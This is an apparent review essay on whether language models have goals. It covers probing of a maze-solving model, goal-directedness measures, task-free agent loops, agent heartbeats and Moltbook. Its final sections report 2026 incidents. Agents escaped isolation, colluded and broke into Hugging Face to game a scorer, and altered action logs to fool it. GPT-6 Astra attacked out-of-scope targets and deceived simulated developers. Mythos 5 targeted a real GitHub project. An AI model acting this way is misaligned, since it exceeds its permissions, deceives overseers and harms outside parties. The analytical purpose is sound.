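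Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity, all at once so that it couldn't guess later moves from earlier ones. The decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activity from before. It was best at predicting the first five moves together when it used activity from before the reasoning, but it got all five right in only 7.3% of runs. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. They suggest that reasoning turns a rough longer plan into a definite next step.

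The researchers tested whether the model uses the information that the probes read. They took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied the activity of one layer from one run into the other. In 456 attempts, this never changed the move. Copying the activity of all layers at once did change it, but copying all layers for the part of the text that contains the grid comes close to showing the model a different grid. In the Othello model, by contrast, the represented board did affect the moves. There is therefore much stronger evidence that GPT-OSS-20B contains information about its goal than that this particular information guides it.

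The probes found the square marked G, but this doesn't show that the model represented G as a *goal*, since a model told to avoid G would also need to represent its location. To find a represented goal, researchers would have to compare instructions to reach G and to avoid it on the same grids, and look for activity that marks G as the place to reach.

The study's main analysis covers one model on one kind of task, with the whole grid visible. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps needlessly. Arghal and colleagues set these cases aside because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or weren't pursuing the goal.

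### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much evidence a system's moves provide that it has a goal, which counting the good moves doesn't do. The measure is based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. It compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a certain goal with one that gives every option the same probability. The more the assumption improves the prediction, the higher the score.

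The measure has to allow for systems that pursue a goal clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore assume that the system achieves the goal to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why they call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a single decision among $n$ options, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right] \qquad \text{with} \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a',s)}}$$

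Here $U(a,s)$ is how well action $a$ is expected to serve the goal in situation $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the system does. The second formula has the same form as the softmax for choosing tokens, with $\beta$ in place of $1/T$. A system with a high $\beta$ nearly always takes the best option, and one with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. We use the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's behaviour.

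Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. If getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1, the best $\beta$ is about 1.1, which predicts exactly this 90%. The score is

$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37$$

The unit is the *nat*, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. The same calculation works for a thermostat that can turn the heating on or off and has the "goal" of keeping a room at 20 degrees.

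| System | How often it takes the option that serves the goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes either way at random | 50% | 0 |
| Mouse that usually goes towards the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Mouse that nearly always does | 90% | 0.37 |
| Mouse that nearly always goes away from it | 10% | 0.37 |
| Working thermostat | 100% | 0.69 |
| Thermostat with its wires crossed | 0% | 0.69 |

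So a thermostat can score higher than a mouse. A follower of Dennett can accept this, because assuming a goal does help us predict a thermostat, but it means that a high score is not evidence of beliefs or desires. The score doesn't test for adaptation either. The thermostat with crossed wires heats a hot room and so fails to keep it at 20 degrees, yet it gets the maximum score because it is consistently wrong. MacDermott and colleagues mention that systems that do worse than chance could be given a negative score. Even then, a working thermostat would score highly, although it wouldn't adapt to a failed radiator by opening a window.

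To apply the measure to a language model, we have to choose the goal carefully. If we allow any goal about the model's own text, a model that always gives the same reply gets the highest possible score, for pursuing the goal of writing that reply. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. It makes more sense to choose a goal about something the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests.

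The goal must also account for the prompt. Suppose half of our prompts tell a model to fetch the cheese and half tell it to avoid the cheese, and it always follows the instruction. If we measure only whether it gets the cheese, it scores zero, like the mouse that wanders at random. If we count the instruction as part of the goal, it scores 0.69. The model appears to have a consistent tendency to follow instructions but no tendency to seek cheese.

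### Which goal, exactly?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem, since we would still have to decide which of several similar goals an inner state stands for.

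Some of these questions can be answered, though. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Rajcic and Søgaard can reply that there will always be a finer distinction we haven't tested. That's true, but it's also true of people. A woman who phones her brother about their mother's birthday may not have settled whether she wants a party or just wants to have done something. So a goal may have no single best description, but it doesn't follow that all descriptions are equally good.

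They object on more practical grounds that the calculations soon become unmanageable when systems respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. This matters for chatbots because a user's next message depends on the last reply.

### Using the abilities it has

A poor result may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this factor by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it is given. Their score is

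$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model could manage 17.4 given how well it measures, and it actually manages 16.6. Its score is then 1.6 divided by 2.4, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

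To estimate $R^*$, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated what a model with those abilities would achieve. In one task, the models could measure blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so a careful builder would measure several times. In another, they had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, they had to build such towers while some moves went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared. The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

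Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

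The score assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the large task, and that it understands how the parts fit together. Judging by the records, the models nearly always seem to have understood this. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores may not apply to current models. Arghal and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, but they compared its moves with the best possible moves and didn't calculate this score.

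When a goal depends on something outside the text, a model can't consistently achieve it just by writing text that sounds right. Everitt and colleagues found incidentally that models that reason at length often made up the replies the block world was supposed to give. A made-up report that the tower is standing fits the request very well, but the model hasn't built the tower. In the grid experiment, too, a plausible story about reaching G would not have moved A.

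### Making the outcome worthless

The experiment with the keys comes close to the devaluation test, in which rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has become unattractive. The model always fetched the key when a door made it useful, and mostly left the key alone when there was no door. But the model's input showed that there was no door, whereas nothing in front of the rats showed that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

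A closer counterpart might start with a model that has two tools and learns by using them that one produces red gems and the other green gems, both of which earn points. The experimenter takes the tools away and lets the model learn that red gems no longer earn anything. She then returns the tools but hides what they produce. If the model was using the tools to earn points, it should now prefer the one that makes green gems. She should also run a copy that learns that *green* gems have become worthless, in case any bad news makes the model avoid the first tool.

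In this version, everything the model learns is in its transcript. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) outlines a version that changes the model's parameters. The experimenter trains two identical copies of a model, one briefly and the other for much longer, by rewarding their responses to certain cues. She then makes the outcome worthless, either by saying so or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and tests both copies without feedback. If the copy with long training kept responding while correctly stating that the outcome was worthless, its behaviour would look very much like habit.

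Schulz and Scheuber proposed this design but did not run it. They mention a related result, that GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text, which suggests that it used information about which actions led to which outcomes.

Schulz and Scheuber's main worry is that a model may respond as its training text predicts. They discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event. When they asked three models from other developers how a person would score, all three predicted both the direction and the size of the change. GPT-4's answers therefore can't show whether it was in an anxious state or was continuing a familiar kind of text. Training text also includes many accounts of people who stop collecting things that have lost their value. To deal with this problem, Schulz and Scheuber would compare a trained model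 with a *told copy*, which is given a description of the training instead of the training itself. If both behave the same way, the training has produced no behavior that the description couldn't.

The worry that a model is only imitating people is more serious for anxiety than for goals. Someone can write down an anxious person's answers without being anxious, but has to solve a new maze to write down the moves of a person who solves it. If the model's moves depend on where they lead, and change when that changes, they meet the definition of goal-directed action, even if the model learned to make such moves by imitating people. Imitation can't establish that the model cares about getting there, and the devaluation test doesn't establish that for rats either.

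Passing the test also would not show that a model plans step by step. As *Predictive representations* (2024) points out, an animal could pass by storing a summary of what usually follows each action and looking up what those outcomes are now worth. Its behaviour would still count as goal-directed, because the summary is about outcomes. To test for planning, the experimenter could keep the value of the gems the same and change what each action leads to, for example by telling the model that the two tools have swapped products.

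### Whose goal is it?

The researchers wanted A to reach G. One might object that the goal was therefore theirs, and that the model was only their instrument and had no more of a goal of its own than a hammer does.

But where a goal comes from is a separate question from who pursues it. A passenger tells a taxi driver to go to a hotel, and the driver turns round when she sees that the bridge is closed. The passenger's wish explains why they are going to the hotel, but to explain why the car turned round, we have to mention that the driver was trying to get there. Similarly, the model, unlike a hammer, had to work out its own route, so the researchers' wish explains why it was heading for G but not why it went left at a particular wall.

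The objector can answer that the driver takes passengers where they want to go because she has a goal of her own, earning a living. A model has no such reason for adopting its user's goal. Its training to be helpful may give it something similar, but it would take further tests to show whether this is a goal or just a disposition. Everitt and colleagues, whose score covers only the goal in the prompt, note that training may also have taught models to give short answers and finish quickly. If so, a model that measures each block only once may be balancing the prompt's goal against other aims, as people and animals balance a task against saving energy.

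Some theories, including those of Barandiaran and Almendros and of van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, require an agent's goals to be its own. A goal given in a prompt does not meet that requirement in either theory, so all four researchers could accept everything the experiments show about the model's pursuit of G and still deny that the model is an agent.

Separating the pursuit of a goal from its origin also has the drawback of making goals rather common. A phone's route planner would have one, since it finds another way when a road is closed, even though its destination comes entirely from the user. The model differs from the route planner mainly in the range of tasks it can take on. A user can tell it to stay away from G, or to visit every corner first, though nobody built it for either task. How well it does these tasks is a fact about the model, even though the user chooses them. Testing whether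 a model has any goals *besides* those it is given would require leaving that choice open.

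## Language-model agents left without a task

If a model has goals of its own, they should show in what it does when it has no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models from the summer of 2025 without a task and recorded what they did.

### Ten cycles with nothing to do

An ordinary agent loop ends when the model finishes its task. Szeider's loop called the model again as soon as the model finished a reply, and the note the model wrote to itself in one cycle became input for the next. The model could save notes in a database, search and delete them, and send messages to a human operator, who answered but usually didn't start a conversation. It had no other tools, so it couldn't run any program it wrote.

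Every cycle began with the same instruction, in which Szeider called the model "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and told it, "You have no external task and can do what you want." He added that it existed in cycles and kept its memories between them, that "all activity must originate from you", and that it "must proactively choose what to explore", then wrote "Enjoy!" before the technical notes.

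Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent proposed an algorithm based on the scent trails that ants use to mark good routes, adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad ones. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation. It spent the last cycle thinking through what the program would do, and found four bugs.

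In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted that it would start its ninth cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes about itself. In the other seven runs, the agent developed theories about its own nature. One Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship with all its planks replaced is still the same ship, and went on to theories of consciousness.

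| Model | Runs with a project | Runs with experiments on itself | Runs with theories about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Szeider describes GPT-5, o3 and Opus as deterministic because each followed a single pattern in all three of its runs, but three runs are too few to show this. A model that followed one pattern in 80% of runs would still follow it in all three about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Szeider also used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, which tend to make repeated runs more alike. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok ran at a temperature of 0 and showed all three patterns.

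The operator's replies are a bigger problem because they clearly influenced some runs of the three models that sent the most messages. None of these models settled on a project. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the point was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. When an Opus agent asked what would count as winning, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent's final reflections were about finitude. The o3 agents averaged less than one message per run, so their projects are better evidence of what a model does without human help.

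Szeider's instruction may also have encouraged the agents to think about themselves, since it told them about their cycles and memories. But every model received the same instruction, and GPT-5 and o3 built things instead. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training and doesn't claim that the models are self-aware. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models yet, though developers have since released successors to all the models tested.

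He calls the behaviour spontaneous, meaning that nobody asked for it in particular. It is hardly spontaneous in the strict sense, because the agents mostly wrote down what they planned to do and then did it. (The Gemini agent's failed prediction is a reminder that a written plan doesn't always control what comes next.)

The o3 agent's work on ants also looks goal-directed, since the agent continued it over several cycles and corrected its own mistakes. But nobody changed the value of the outcome. An experimenter could do so by adding a note to the agent's memory saying that the same algorithm was published years ago. If the agent carried on as before, it might just be writing the next entry in a researcher's diary, a familiar kind of text.

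### What comes out of an almost empty input

Szeider's agents had a page of instructions, but other researchers have given models almost nothing. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the *chat template*, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. *Magpie* (2024) reports that Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, wrote the kind of question a user might ask when it received only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. The researchers collected such questions and used them to train other models.

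The markers showed that it was the user's turn, so the model wrote a question, as users usually do. There is no reason to think that it wanted an answer, even though nobody had asked it for a question.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) left out the template. They gave 16 openly available models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or bare punctuation, and collected 256,000 continuations. More than half of what the GPT-OSS models wrote was programming or mathematics. Llama models wrote more literature, psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek models produced religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, probably because their training data contained many of them. About 7% of all continuations got stuck repeating a phrase.

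When Kwon and Zou put the same openings inside a chat template, the models often asked what the user wanted. A model may write an exam question or ask for a task depending on the format around the same few words, so it is hard to say what a model does "by default".

It would also be a mistake to treat these topics as interests. GPT-OSS models hardly ever wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou point out that they aren't necessarily worse at it. What a model writes from an empty start seems to reflect what its training made likely. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) likewise finds that "unprompted" text mirrors the training data more directly than text that continues a document. (For chat models, "unprompted" there meant an instruction such as "Generate a text", which is a prompt by any ordinary standard.)

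Later training narrows the range of answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares chat models with their *base* versions, which have not yet been trained as assistants. When given vague requests, such as to think of a food, the chat models covered far fewer topics than the base models. When the experimenters began a chat model's answer with a different topic, the model became less certain how to continue. This suggests that it had settled on a topic before it wrote the first word. The request explains why the model names a food, and something in the model explains which food it names. Similarly, a shopper's intention to buy soup doesn't determine which can she takes.

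### Waking on a timer

A personal AI agent works for one person over weeks or months and may have access to their messages, calendar and files. To be useful when its owner isn't writing to it, it needs something else to call it, such as a scheduler. OpenClaw is a program for running such agents, and its *Heartbeat* documentation describes how it schedules these calls. By default, OpenClaw sends the model a standing prompt every 30 minutes as a user message.

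The prompt instructs the model to read a checklist file, if there is one, and follow it strictly. It also includes the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If nothing needs attention, the model is to reply with a fixed code, which the program hides from the owner. The owner might write "anything urgent in the inbox?" on the checklist, hear nothing for two days, and then get a message about an unpaid bill. To the owner, the agent seems to have sent the message unprompted, though it had received the same prompt almost a hundred times by then.

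If the checklist is empty, the program skips the call to save money. If the checklist file doesn't exist, the program still calls the model, and "the model decides what to do". A finished background job can also wake the agent before the next heartbeat.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in its agent Hermes. A user writes an instruction once, such as checking newly installed software every ten minutes, and the program resends it as an ordinary user message whenever the interval has passed and the conversation is idle.

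A heartbeat with a checklist amounts to a repeated request. The agent may have to judge what is urgent, but its owner has decided what it looks at. Without a checklist, the heartbeat is closer to Szeider's loop, though the prompt still directs the model to look for things that need attention.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents typically ran on OpenClaw, with a heartbeat that prompted them at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and perhaps post something. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. They debated their own consciousness, declared humanity obsolete and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. News reports treated this as a sign that machines had begun to act on their own.

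People were behind much of it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent. To estimate how many agents ran by themselves, Li measured how regularly they posted, using the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between posts:

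$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts is 0 when the posts are perfectly regular. Li reasons that a timer produces fairly even gaps and that a person who steps in makes them uneven. Over two weeks, 9,838 accounts posted at least five times. Li classes 15.3% of them as autonomous, with a CoV below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced, with a CoV above 1. The rest fall in between.

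The classification works only if an agent posts nearly every time it wakes. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours without any human involvement and has a probability $p$ of posting each time. Its gaps then have

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on one waking in five has a CoV of 0.89, which falls in the unclear middle group. To count as autonomous, it must post on more than three wakings in four. If it also finds more to say on some days than on others, its CoV can rise above 1, and Li's method would then classify it as human-influenced. So an agent that often decides not to post looks less autonomous than one that posts whenever the timer goes off.

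Regular posting doesn't show that an agent chose what to post either, because, as Li acknowledges, an owner can have it post advertisements on a regular schedule.

Li checks the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li says in one place that human-run accounts came back first, and that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, but says in another that timer-driven agents resumed before their owners returned. The percentages are therefore rough at best.

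Li's search for the origins of six viral themes is more informative, because none of the themes started with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human", for example, appeared in the site's instructions to agents, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with.

Other studies of the site leave open whether people wrote some of the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but didn't check whether every account was non-human. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, couldn't verify that they all were.

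Even when a model wrote the posts, a person had usually set it up. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, though some probably give it more latitude than others. For example, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a file that gives the agent "FULL autonomy to act independently", tells it not to wait for human input, and says that it is "better to engage than stay silent". An agent with this file is following its owner's instructions even when it posts something that nobody specifically requested.

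*Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting volume and comment rates changed when the site's instructions changed, and that hard limits had an effect overnight. But the agents' flattering tone and the sameness of their identities persisted, which the study attributes to the underlying models.

### Is a timer a prompt?

On one interpretation, loops, timers and opening instructions are all prompts, so nothing in these cases is self-initiated. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* takes this view of Moltbook. It argues that people register their agents and direct them to subjects, the heartbeat then encourages the agents to take part, and the agents' behaviour remains bound to identifiable inputs. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) also counts a schedule as an external trigger.

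This is clearly right about some cases. A checklist is a request, and so are Szeider's instruction and a file that tells an agent to take the initiative. Szeider's agents were in much the same position as Libet's students, who had agreed to move whenever they felt like it. But an instruction to explore something doesn't explain why an agent explored ants in particular.

The rival interpretation is that a loop or timer only enables the system to act, as waking does for an animal. If a woman's alarm wakes her at seven and she decides at twenty past to phone her brother, the alarm made the call possible but didn't prompt it. Likewise, experimenters kept the fly in the lit white drum, but nobody thinks the steady light triggered any particular turn. Szeider's instruction was just as constant from cycle to cycle, so on this interpretation it didn't trigger any particular action either.

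But a system doesn't initiate an action just because the prompt leaves open what it does. The same coin can get crisps from one vending machine and chocolate from another, and a machine that picks snacks at random can deliver either, but the coin triggers the delivery in every case. So neither the contrast between GPT-5 and Opus nor the variety of Grok's runs shows that the agents initiated anything.

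The alarm differs from the coin because much happens in the woman after she wakes, and this explains why she rings when she does. Waking is therefore a poor comparison for a single heartbeat, since the model does no computation before the prompt arrives and stops once it has answered. The comparison fits Szeider's loop better. By the sixth cycle, the o3 agent was doing mathematics because of notes it had written in earlier cycles. The program started the sixth cycle, as it would have whatever the notes contained.

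One could also count the scheduler as part of the agent, which would make the timer no more an outside event than a person's body clock is. The agent's behaviour would then literally meet the definition of self-initiated behaviour, but the system would work in the same way.

### A faster clock

Changing how often the timer wakes the agent would help decide between the two interpretations. Suppose an agent without a checklist wakes 48 times a day and starts something new six of those times, and an experimenter then makes it wake 96 times a day. If each waking acts as a prompt with the same one-in-eight chance of making the agent start something, it will start about 12 things a day. If waking only keeps the agent running, and it starts things when its notes give it a reason to, it will still start about six.

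A steady number of posts isn't decisive on its own, since a rule against posting more than six times a day would also produce one. So the experimenter should also vary what the agent remembers and what the prompt says.

| Change | If the timer acts as a prompt | If the timer acts like waking |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many wakings | About twice as many new activities | About as many as before |
| Same wakings, different notes in memory | Little effect on when it starts something | It starts at different times, which fit the notes |
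| A blank message instead of the instruction | It stops, or asks what to do | It continues what it was doing |

An agent could also fall in between. For example, it might keep working on its project after a blank message but do twice as much work when it woke twice as often.

If the results favoured waking, one could call the model every second, and the calls would matter no more than the ticks of a computer's clock. Everything the agent did would depend on them, but they wouldn't explain why it did one thing rather than another, or why it acted when it did.

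A defender of the prompt interpretation can object that the notes have a history, which goes back to the first instruction and the model's training. They do, but the woman's call to her brother has a history too, and it is still self-initiated. If an owner had written the note that made the agent start, the trigger would be easy to identify, and it would be a delayed request. The relevant notes are those the agent wrote while pursuing something nobody had assigned.

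Ferreira sets a related standard for what he calls proactive agency. The system must judge, in light of its standing commitments, whether a situation calls for any behaviour at all, and it may deliberately do nothing. A user may have given it those commitments, so an agent could meet this standard without having goals of its own, just as a night nurse can decide when to wake a doctor without having decided what the ward is for.

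Szeider's agents had little opportunity to do nothing, because each reply led straight to another call, with an instruction that they must choose something to explore. The experiment would be worth repeating with permission to stay idle and with hundreds of cycles instead of ten. If an o3 agent then replied "nothing to do" every time, its earlier projects were probably responses to the instruction. If it stayed idle for 40 cycles and then went back to its ant simulation because it had thought of a way to fix it, the call that began that cycle would be a poor explanation of why it resumed work.

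## Agents that do what nobody asked

An agent with a task can also do things that the task didn't include. Suppose a manager asks his clerk to file a letter, and she finds the cabinet locked. She forces open his desk, takes the key and files the letter. The prompt conditional, "if prompted to V, then V", is true of her, but it doesn't cover her forcing open the desk, which nobody asked her to do.

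"Nobody asked her to" can mean three things. Behaviour is *unprompted*, or self-initiated, if no identifiable outside event triggers it. An example is the clerk coming in one Sunday to tidy the shelves because she feels like it. Behaviour is *unrequested* if nobody asked for it, even if a request set it off. Forcing the desk is unrequested but prompted, since she did it only because the manager wanted the letter filed. Behaviour can also aim at *an end nobody supplied*. For example, the clerk might see a salary list in the open desk and read it out of curiosity, which doesn't help with the filing.

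News reports tend to conflate unrequested, unprompted and spontaneous action. In August 2026, the *Incident Report* of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations by agents it was testing. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 instances. But the agents were working on a task AISI had given them, so the attacks were unrequested rather than unprompted. The word "spontaneous" causes similar confusion. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI had found in December 2025 that no model it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The agents in the 2026 attacks attempted something harmful, but they didn't act spontaneously in the strict sense, because they had a task to complete and often planned what they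 did.

### Breaking into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

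Each agent's task was to break into a particular program through one specified weakness. The instructions said that any other approach would fail the test. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to pass anyway. Within hours they had worked out the answer that was supposed to prove success. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scoring worked. METR judges that learning about the scoring was a stronger motive than stealing solutions, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

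Nobody requested the attack, and METR found that the agents recognised this in their reasoning. The attack was still prompted, because OpenAI's task started each of these runs and other agents then sent messages asking for help.

It's harder to say whether anyone gave the agents their goal. OpenAI asked them to break into a program in a certain way, and they tried to get a pass. Nobody had asked for a pass by any available means, but the instructions presented passing as the mark of success, much as a school presents grades. A pupil who copies her homework still wants something the school told her to value, though she has dropped the reason for valuing it.

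Helping other agents is a better candidate for a goal nobody supplied. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the rest, even though this would probably ruin their own task, and METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". No person asked for these sacrifices, but some agents acted as recruiters, seeking out others with little chance left of passing and pressing them to volunteer. One researcher also told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases.

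### Attacking targets outside the task

On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted routes had apparently already failed when Astra began.

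These attacks were also prompted but unrequested, and Astra seems to have made them to further the task it already had. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets, and it is hard to blame vague wording for those.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because the reply was automated, it wasn't evidence that anyone wanted the attack.

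The 29.2% figure isn't an estimate of how often Astra exceeds its instructions in ordinary use. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions.

### Open means, forbidden means and mistakes

Doing what someone asks normally involves steps they didn't request. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI gave agents an objective in a simulated company network and let them choose how to achieve it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and they succeeded in every run they completed. Nobody objected to these steps, though none had been specifically requested. The Hugging Face attack needs more explanation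 because the instructions had ruled it out.

An agent can also do something unwanted because its operators have misinformed it. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its model Claude reached the open internet during tests. The operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it. Claude was in much the same position as the man who sprayed his lawn with grass killer by mistake. If Claude acted intentionally, it intended to attack a simulated target.

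| Case | Did a prompt start it? | Did the request allow the means? | Did anyone supply the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | No | Partly: the agents wanted to pass, but also helped one another |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks | Yes | No | Apparently |
| Claude's attacks during the misconfigured tests | Yes | Yes, going by what the operators had told it | Yes |
| AISI's test with the means left open | Yes | Yes | Yes |

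### Means to an end

If a clerk is asked to file a letter and forces open a desk, the request can't fully explain what she did, because it didn't include forcing the desk. We can explain it by saying that she wanted to file the letter, found the cabinet locked and thought the key was in the desk. On the goal-directed reading, the same kind of explanation applies whenever an agent uses means that nobody requested, because the agent uses them expecting to bring about some outcome.

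The best evidence for this reading is the agents' mistake about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI never ran the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed with the answer they already had. A system that simply handed in a correct answer whenever it had one would have done so, but the agents spent days trying to get round the check. This is easy to explain if they were trying to pass and were wrong about what passing required.

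They also tried to alter the records of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read, but made no attempt to alter their written reasoning. This selectiveness fits an attempt to fool the scorer as they pictured it. METR isn't sure of the explanation and suggests that training may have left them unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, which would make the selectiveness more like a habit.

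Another incident from July 2026 was similar. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SecurityBrief UK reports AISI's explanation that the agent persistently pursued the objective it had received.

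If this reading is right, the agents' goal wasn't to comply. A clerk who only wanted to do as her manager asked would have told him that the cabinet was locked. So evidence that an agent has a goal can also be evidence that the goal differs from what the user wanted.

### Malfunctions of a system driven by its input

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* argues that models in general remain bound to their inputs. The preprint holds that a language model only ever functions or malfunctions, and that people decide which by comparing its outputs with their own purposes. On this view, researchers who call a model "misaligned" when it acts against instructions are describing a malfunction in words that suggest intention. The preprint applies this point to earlier tests for scheming and blackmail, arguing that such tests are possible only because the model can't choose otherwise, so whatever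 it does is a function of the testing environment.

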